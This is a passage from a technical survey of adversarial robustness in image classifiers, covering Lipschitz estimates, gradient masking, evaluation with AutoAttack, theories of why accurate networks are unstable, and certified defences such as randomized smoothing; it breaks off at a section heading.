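One reason is that L depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 raises L tenfold and changes no label. Once a network labels its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the scores, which raises L without moving the decision boundary. In a two-class network, for example, increasing the margin from 2 to 20 raises the probability of the correct class from 88% to practically 100%. *RobustBench* found that most robust networks were underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were lower than their accuracy warranted, while the ordinary network was overconfident. Some of the 16-fold difference in L between Yang and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained networks may therefore be a difference in scale.

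Even at the same scale, two networks can have different margins. Suppose the gap between the top two scores has an L of 26 in both. A margin of 2 then guarantees a radius of 0.077, while a margin of 0.5 guarantees only 0.019, so an attack of size 0.031 cannot succeed against the first network but may succeed against the second. Such a difference could explain the result for gradient regularisation on CIFAR-10. Multiplying that network's L by the radius gives 0.88, which limits how far the gap between two outputs can move on the average image, provided the search found the steepest places. The limit for adversarial training is almost the same, at 0.81, yet the attack changed the answer on only about half of the images that the adversarially trained network had labelled correctly, compared with about three quarters for gradient regularisation. Yang and colleagues' tables do not give the margins,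 so we cannot tell whether they account for the difference.

Averages can also hide vulnerable inputs. Suppose two networks each have a margin of 1 on all of ten images. In the first, L is 28 around every image, so an attack of size 0.031 can move the gap by at most 0.87 and never succeeds. In the second, L is 40 around six images and 10 around the other four. The average is still 28, but the same attack can move the gap by up to 1.24 on the six images, so it may succeed there.

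The slope at an image, unlike the largest slope in a ball around it, gives no information about the slope nearby. For example, suppose the gap between two scores stays at 10 up to a distance of 0.01 from the image, then falls linearly to −10 at a distance of 0.02. At the image, the slope is zero, the margin is large and the loss is tiny, but the label changes at a distance of 0.015. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that, in general, the local Lipschitz constant around a point can be arbitrarily large, however large the margin and however small the loss at that point.

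They used this to criticise methods that save computing time by attacking only some of the training images, chosen by their loss or margin. Their own method compares the scores of an image with those of a flipped, shifted or partly erased copy, and divides the difference by the ℓ2 distance between the two images. It then attacks the 20–30% of images with the highest ratios. On several datasets, this gave robust accuracy comparable to or better than that of other training methods. If the altered copy lies inside the ball, the ratio cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant. But a flipped photograph usually lies far outside a ball of radius 8/255, so the ratio is better treated as a rough guide to sensitivity than as a measurement of the slope an attacker would exploit.

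Smooth behaviour within one attack radius gives no assurance about a larger one, as an experiment in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) shows. Durgule trained two small networks on pictures of clothing, one against attacks of size 0.1 and the other against attacks of size 0.2. During attacks of size 0.1, the average loss rose in much the same way for both networks, and the final values differed by only 0.052. Their robust accuracies at that size were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. At size 0.2, they were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish levels of robustness, but this conclusion rests on comparing curves at size 0.1 with accuracies at size 0.2.

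Durgule's measurements of gradient direction also reflect curvature. At the first step of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the network trained at 0.2. The gradient turned far more in the second network, yet that network was more robust at both radii.

Finally, the norm used to define L may differ from the one that limits the attack. The weighted sum with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of about 0.55, as does a sum with one weight of 0.55 and the rest zero. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can change the first sum by up to 0.96 but the second by only 0.017. Liang and Huang cite a network designed so that no layer could increase ℓ2 distances. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 was 8.4%, while the best networks at the time reached 59.5%. They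 present this as a reason to doubt that small norms help, but the constraint did not directly limit ℓ∞ changes.

### Gradient masking

All these examples assume that the estimate of L is correct. Estimators that search or sample, like most attacks, need informative gradients, which some networks lack. Gradient masking is any defence that makes the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by making it zero, noisy or misleading. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

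Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant can make a gradient-based attack fail. If scaling raises the margin between the correct and wrong logits from 20 to 200, the wrong class gets a probability of about 10^−87. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the computed gradient of the usual loss is also zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The network is exactly as vulnerable as before, because scaling doesn't change any of its predicted labels.

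Masking can also come from curvature. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), training against one-step attacks can produce a network whose loss is no longer close to linear near the image. The one-step attack then moves in the wrong direction and fails. This is consistent with the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose networks trained against one-step attacks did not resist multi-step attacks at larger radii.

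A network with masked gradients can distort the comparison between smoothness and robustness, because Yang and colleagues used gradient steps both to find the steepest ratio and to attack. If the gradients are uninformative, the estimate of L is too low and the measured robust accuracy is too high, so the network appears to confirm the correlation. Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with another gradient-based attack, which is some reassurance. *RobustBench* measures robust accuracy more reliably, since AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, but its estimates of L still depend on gradients.

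### The dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER, which estimates L by extrapolating from gradients at random points around an image, became the main test case. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple counterexample in which every pixel value is rounded up to the next multiple of 1/255 before it reaches an easily fooled network. Rounding leaves an ordinary 8-bit image unchanged, so the network is as accurate as before. But the output is constant between multiples, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point, and CLEVER gives the same result as it would for a constant function, which no perturbation can fool. An attacker can still use a perturbation computed without the rounding, because rounding moves each value by less than 1/255.

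CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz continuous functions, which excludes a staircase function because it has jumps. Goodfellow addressed this by replacing each jump with a very narrow ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. If the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER's random sample points will almost certainly miss them.

For images, the ramps have to be extremely narrow. CLEVER samples 512,000 points around an image, and each point in a CIFAR-10 ball has 3,072 values, any of which could land on a ramp. For CLEVER to have an even chance of missing them all, the ramps can take up only about four ten-billionths of each step. With wider ramps, CLEVER would find some very steep gradients and give the network a low robustness score. The counterexample is still valid because the theory allows such ramps, but a designer would have to build them on purpose.

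Goodfellow's argument about real computers matters more in practice. Computers round every number to a finite number of bits, so any function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps, and the conditions of CLEVER's theory never strictly hold. This is usually harmless, but a sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, can saturate so completely that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

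Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER uses the scores before they are converted into probabilities, so saturation in that last step does not affect it. They added that it computes gradients at many perturbed images, some of which are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients around the original. For networks with a rounding step, they proposed computing gradients as if that step left its input unchanged.

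This reply deals with the staircase as long as the user knows it is there, but not with saturated units deeper in the network or masking that nobody has noticed. Goodfellow's more general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" also stands, so a security claim needs a certificate or, failing that, a serious attempted attack.

### How evaluations changed

Later evaluations are designed to keep gradient masking from producing false results. RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs. It also excludes networks that have random components or run an optimisation while classifying. Its founders argue that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without substantially improving robustness, and that no standard test of them is reliable.

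For the networks it accepts, AutoAttack combines methods with different weaknesses. One version of projected gradient descent maximises a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by 10, which removes the problem of scale. Square Attack needs no gradients, because it changes patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. With less information, it should normally do worse than the gradient-based attacks, so if it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after they have finished, AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable.

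The warning arose from a defence whose developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with Square Attack alone accounting for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. Three other published defences on the leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 1.5%. RobustBench now treats AutoAttack and attacks designed for a particular defence as complementary, and aims to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

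Researchers have also begun to check whether the attacks worked. Studies of ordinary training had disagreed about whether larger networks are more or less robust, and Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that failed attacks explained the disagreement. They trained networks of ten sizes for each design, attacked them with projected gradient descent, used a tool to check for known ways such attacks fail, and repeated the test with AutoAttack. The tool found no such failures, and the larger networks were more robust. Wu and colleagues found that width reduces stability in adversarially trained networks with a fixed penalty, so their result does not contradict this one.

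*Measuring the False Sense of Security* argues for measuring how much a network masks its gradients, so that developers would not need a new attack for every suspicious network. This would be similar to monitoring overfitting with accuracy on held-out data. Automatic detection is still at an early stage. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a test that recognised 11 of 12 network configurations known to mask their gradients, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

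## Why accurate networks are unstable near the data, and whether they must be

Ordinary training produces networks whose scores change steeply around real images, and adversarial training reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some of the causes researchers have proposed are specific to current methods, while others would make the instability unavoidable for any accurate classifier.

### What training error leaves open

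Training lowers a network's loss at the training images, and test error is an average over other images drawn in the same way. Neither involves the points right beside an image, as Shalizi pointed out in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. Even ten million images leave big gaps around each one, so training on them does nothing to make the network continuous at small scales, and test error cannot show whether it is.

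This explains why instability can go unnoticed, but not why it arises. If nothing constrains a network between the images, its scores could just as well be flat there. The other explanations are attempts to explain why the scores are steep instead.

### Scores that are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. An earlier guess was that they are too nonlinear, with scores that vary wildly between training points. Designers choose units such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but when a score is linear in thousands of inputs, many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score. On this account, a network can be smooth, in that it has low curvature, and still be vulnerable because its slope is too large.

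A purely linear classifier had the same weakness. When telling handwritten 3s from 7s, it had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after a change of 0.25 per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores are high only near stored reference points. It mislabelled 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

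The linear account also predicts that different networks will make the same mistakes, since they learn similar weights from similar data. Among attacked digits that both a deep network and a linear classifier mislabelled, the two assigned the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network and the RBF network agreed on 54.3% of their shared errors. An average of twelve networks still had an error rate of 91.1% under attack, though averaging should remove most adversarial examples if they came from quirks of individual networks.

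However, linearity cannot be the whole cause. If the loss were linear throughout the ball, a single gradient step would find the worst perturbation, and further steps would not improve the attack. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a twenty-step attack lowered accuracy by ten percentage points more than a one-step attack did.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a similar weakness exists in convolutional networks before any training. These networks, the standard design for photographs, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The theorem concerns a two-class network with random weights, whose answer is the sign of a single score. For any fixed input with values no larger than 1, a single gradient step of constant ℓ2 length reverses the answer with probability at least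 95%.

The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The score at x is at most some constant a in size.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within distance 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope is therefore at least 2C/3 along a path of length 2a/C that follows the gradient. The score changes by at least 4a/3 along this path, which is more than a, so its sign reverses. A longer argument covers a single straight step. The third fact is a form of near-linearity, so the proof supports Goodfellow and colleagues' account, at least for random weights.

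For typical inputs, the required distance is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. An image with 3,072 values and a root-mean-square value of 0.5 has a length of about 28, so ‖x‖/√d is 0.5. By comparison, a change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The theorem leaves out constants that depend on the network's design, so 0.5 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their widths vary, and smooth units, which excludes ReLU. Because the network is untrained, the result concerns changes in its predictions rather than the loss of correct answers. It suggests that trained networks could be unstable because training fails to remove an instability that was already there.

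### Features that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead attributed adversarial examples to features in the data that are useful but not robust. A feature here is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if that number correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation remains under the worst perturbation in the ball. Training for accuracy encourages a network to use all the useful features it can find. Its scores must then be steep in the directions that change the non-robust features, and making it smoother would reduce accuracy.

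In their main experiment, an attack slightly alters each training image until an ordinary network assigns it to the next class in the list. An altered airplane, for example, is classified as an automobile. The experimenters label each image with its new class and train a new network on the results. To a person, every label is wrong, so a network that learned the visible shapes would call every ordinary airplane an automobile and get nothing right on the unaltered test set. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and the new network was right 33.4% of the time. When the target classes were chosen at random, it was right 62.0% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the labels of real photographs.

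This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since all of them can learn a pattern that is in the data. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss such patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or they cannot take in fine detail spread over a whole image. The patterns could still be real properties of the objects.

A companion experiment built images that contained, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the feature account, describes it as tracing vulnerability purely to the data. If the data were the only cause, ordinary training on these images should produce a robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such training raised accuracy under attacks of size 3/255 from 3.7% to 42.2%. At 8/255,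 accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using fragile features, so which features a network uses depends on how it processes images as well as on the data.

### Attacks that exploit one network's quirks

Crawford and colleagues also asked how many adversarial examples use predictive features. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. If an altered image changes the four networks' average output about as much as a real photograph of the other class would, the attack has probably changed a feature of the data. If their average output hardly changes, the attack has exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

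They scaled the change so that 1 is the typical difference between two real photographs, one from each class. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

| Attack radius | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | 3.5% |

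Weak attacks on the ordinary network mostly exploit bugs, while strong ones almost always change features. The bugs still exist at larger radii, since every perturbation within 1/255 also lies within 8/255, but the gradient leads a stronger attack towards the features.

Two further results support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues designed attacks that fooled one network but left the other four unaffected. When they altered the attacked images with the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the attacked network returned to the original label on 85.7% of them, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with images from the attacks that fooled only one network, the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

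The loss curves sharply around bugs, but around attacks that change features it curves about as much as it does around natural images. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that penalises a loss that rises when the weights change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average ℓ2 change needed to alter features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. At 8/255, the network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation had 0.6% robust accuracy. Lower curvature thus protects against some weak attacks but does not remove the slope in feature directions.

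Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose a mechanism inside the network. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but then the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. With three concepts spaced evenly around a plane, for example, pushing one up by 1 pushes each of the others down by ½. An attacker can use this interference to change one concept by changing another. In artificial settings where the researchers controlled the overlap, this interference was enough to create adversarial vulnerability. They present this mechanism as a complement to explanations based on the data.

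### The inputs that a network confidently accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all of image space instead of the neighbourhood of each photograph. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They hypothesise that this set extends in so many directions that every image lies close to it.

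To sample the set for "cat", they start with an image of uniform random noise. They then take projected gradient steps that raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. The only limit on the change is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. They do this from many random starts, up to a million per class on CIFAR-10.

They then estimate the dimension of the sampled set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

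(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, this equals k. With a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.01 in a thousand more, it is about 40. The other method uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In high dimensions these distances are nearly equal, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous.

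| CIFAR-10, averaged over classes | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Inputs accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 or more |

The space has 3,072 dimensions, so the ordinary network's set extends in nearly all of them. (In their opening illustration, Salvatore and colleagues contrast 3,060 with about 20, taking one number from each column.) An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP gave similar results, and its set for a string of meaningless letters was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

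A toy model connects dimension with distance. Suppose the accepted set is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two independent random points in the cube differ by 1/6 on average in each squared coordinate. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing can reduce this difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers a length R of it.

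Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii from between 6 and 30. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (At full dimension the formula gives about 11, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.) A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the ℓ2 length of the largest change allowed at 8/255. The toy model therefore shows the trend but does not account for adversarial examples of the usual size.

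If the hypothesis is right, networks with smaller perceptual manifolds should be more robust. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The dimension of the manifolds fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The squared distance from a random starting image to the accepted set rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. For one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, horse, dog and deer were the lowest-dimensional classes, and some of the images sampled from them were recognisable. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

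The correlation is less informative than it seems because part of it follows from the method. A million samples of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a small step makes the network classify nearly any noise image as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise, and their dimension must be close to 3,060. A low dimension requires long steps, so dimension and distance from the start are not independent measurements. It is still a finding that small steps suffice, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early version of it in 2014. When they added one gradient step to random noise, a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability of at least 50% in 75.3% of attempts.

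The 0.9 threshold may also distort the comparison between networks. Robust networks usually give correctly labelled test photographs a probability of only 0.6–0.7, so a typical photograph of a cat lies outside their accepted set for "cat". Some of the difference in dimension may therefore reflect the scale of the scores, as with Lipschitz constants.

The dimension estimates measure how evenly the samples spread out, not the strict dimension of the set they come from. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any input with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of inputs whose probabilities also exceed 0.9. The full set of these inputs therefore has all 3,072 dimensions. This is true even for a perfectly robust classifier, which must accept a whole ball around each photograph.

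Even a clean correlation between dimension and robustness would not show which causes the other. Adversarial training pushes the other classes' regions away from each image, which could reduce the dimension as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness cannot be attained without reducing the dimension, but testing that would require reducing it by some means other than adversarial training and then measuring robust accuracy.

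### A proof that separated classes allow smoothness

None of these explanations shows that an accurate classifier has to be unstable. Yang and colleagues proved that it does not if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and assign x to the class with the smallest value. Take any member x of class y.

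1. Moving an input by some distance changes its distance to any set by at most that much, by the triangle inequality. Each f_i therefore changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance.
2. At x, f_y is 0, because x belongs to class y. Every other f_j is at least 2, because the other classes are at least 2r away.
3. At any x′ closer to x than r, f_y is below 1 and every other f_j is above 1.

The classifier therefore gives the correct label throughout the ball. Its robust accuracy is 100% at every radius below r, and its scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.

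Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, without three faulty images | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 |

On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance, 2r, is 0.212, so r is 0.106, more than three times the attack radius. Test images are at least 0.220 from every training image of another class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

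Yang and colleagues' argument is weakest where it generalizes from the images in a dataset to all the images that could occur, as they partly acknowledge. They expect close pairs from different classes to be rare, since none appear in the test sets. But in high dimensions, a sample can look well separated even when the classes touch. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and the equator divides the two classes. If we draw 50,000 random points, every pair will almost certainly be at least 1 apart, yet a typical point is only about 0.02 from the equator. We couldn't tell this case from one with a real gap by measuring the distances between points. Bartoldson and colleagues' study of people's labels also suggests that some CIFAR-10 images lie closer to another class than the dataset indicates.

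### Results that seem to contradict the theorem

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of data, every classifier with some error is vulnerable on almost all inputs. Neither result conflicts with the separation theorem, because the theorem has different premises.

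| Result | Assumption about the data | Further assumption | A perturbed input counts as a failure if the model's answer differs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Classes at least 2r apart | Attack radius below r | The original input's true label |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Overlapping classes | Attack can reverse the weak features | The original input's true label |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrated inputs | Classifier already makes some errors | The perturbed input's own true label |

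In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting y, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, the sign of this average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η can shift the weak features' means from ηy to −ηy, which reverses their correlation with the label.

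Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the attack makes an input whose strong feature is right look exactly like an unaltered input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier that is 99% accurate can mislabel at most a fifth of them, so it assigns at least four fifths to that opposite class. It must do the same with the attacked inputs, for which this answer is wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, the limit is pδ/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature is right and δ is the error rate on unaltered inputs.

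More data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. But the example violates both premises of the separation theorem. The classes overlap because normal distributions are unbounded, and the attack is large enough to swap the weak features of the two classes. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, an attack of size 0.031 is less than a sixth of the smallest measured distance between classes.

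After the attack, the evidence favours the opposite label, so even the best possible classifier would give that label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that such changes do not produce proper adversarial examples. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions differ on this point. The objection is sound if the weak features help define the class, but if people would ignore them, as they ignore faint patterns in a photograph, the original label is still the right standard.

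Tsipras and colleagues also make a weaker claim that Yang and colleagues' criticism does not refute. Even if a perfect classifier exists for some task, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features and lose that part under robust training. They found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when training data were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when data were plentiful.

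Mahloujifar and colleagues' result depends on concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, if a set contains at least half of the inputs by probability, almost all the others are close to it. Their proof applies this twice. Suppose a classifier gets only 1% of inputs wrong. Expanding the set of misclassified inputs to include everything within a small distance makes it cover at least half of the space by probability, and expanding it a little further makes it cover nearly all of it. For random strings of 10,000 bits, if a classifier misclassifies 1% of strings, then 99% of all strings are within about 233 bit flips of a misclassified one, regardless of which strings it gets wrong.

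The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, because there is no set of errors to expand. The theorem also rules out large gaps between classes, because if one class contains half of a concentrated space, most members of the other class must lie close to it. Whether the theorem limits image classifiers therefore depends on whether photographs are concentrated at the scale of the attack, which Mahloujifar and colleagues leave for future work. The measurements on datasets do not settle this, because points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are concentrated too.

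### The law of robustness

A smooth, accurate function might exist but be too complicated for a network of practical size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the size required. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions, and their labels contain random noise. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has memorised some of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

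√(nd/p).

Keeping the constant low therefore requires about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit the labels if the model doesn't have to be smooth. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. A model with a hundredth as many parameters would have to be about ten times as steep.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with labels that are random choices of 1 and −1.

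1. The data satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration. A function with Lipschitz constant L is then nearly constant over most inputs, so it can take at least one of the two values on only a tiny share of them, at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. The probability that a given function fits all n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors.
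4. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

The limit is essentially the best possible. One can store all n inputs and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right height at each input.

The number of parameters required for CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the premises. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant d to be a smaller, effective dimension. If it were 20, CIFAR-10 would require a million parameters instead of 1.5 × 10⁸. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke take the effective dimension to be between 15 and 150, which gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at around 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet,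 Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, more than the robust networks of the time had. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption of isoperimetry and could prove only that, for arbitrary data in a bounded space, the Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of √(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough. They note that models with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. They also proved that the constant must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d) for models of any size, but this matters only when the number of examples is exponential in the dimension. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the original law from squared error to common classification losses.

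The law also concerns only the function's steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels while its average squared slope over the data is exponentially small. The law does not apply if training stops before the model starts to memorise noise. They suggest stopping early as a way to avoid needing a large model, and cite experiments in which it improved robustness.

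### Learning a smooth function from finite data

Under the law's assumptions, a network must be large enough, but size alone does not provide a method for finding the function. Yang and colleagues' classifier uses the distance from an input to every possible picture of a class, including pictures nobody has taken. If it uses only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier based on pixel distance, which recognises photographs poorly. The bumps in Bubeck and Sellke's construction fit the training labels perfectly but output zero far from all the training inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted in 2014 that a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that resists attack, but that training will not necessarily find it.

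Current methods can find functions that are robust around the training images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was correct under attack on about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Without an attack, it was correct on 99.8% of the training images and 83.5% of the test images. Most of its failures under attack therefore occurred because the robustness it learned around the training images did not carry over to new ones, not because it was unable to fit the data robustly.

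This supports Yang and colleagues' view that much of the trade-off comes from poor generalisation, and better generalisation helped. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 3 reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 33.3 to 7.9 points and raised test accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout with β = 6 reduced the gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points.

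Robust learning may also need far more data. Wu, Huang and Zhang cite a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, where learning a robust classifier takes about √d times as many examples as learning an accurate one, with d the number of input dimensions. For d = 3,072, that factor is about 55. Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier might be impractical. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and others in which a robust and accurate classifier exists but takes far more computation to find than one that is merely accurate.

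## Guarantees from smoothed and Lipschitz-constrained classifiers

Adversarial training can make a network robust around most of its training images, but it does not guarantee robustness around new ones. Two other methods provide this guarantee, even for large networks, by limiting the slope of the classifier's scores in advance, so that an image's margin gives a useful certified radius. Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's answers over random noise, while Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs.

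### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts with any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. For an image x, g outputs the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of x. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this construction, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest possible one. Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning class. If p is above one half, then g gives the same class to every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

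σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability Φ, as before.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
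4. If the lower bound is above one half, put it into the formula and certify the resulting radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the candidate class may have won the first count partly by luck, and reusing those copies would overstate p.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If 99% of 100,000 sampled copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.989, which reduces the radius to 1.15. Sampling reduces the radius more when f gives nearly every copy the same class. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most about 1.9. Even if f gave the same class to every possible image, making the true radius infinite, a million agreeing copies would raise the certified radius only to about 2.2.

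### Why the vote changes slowly

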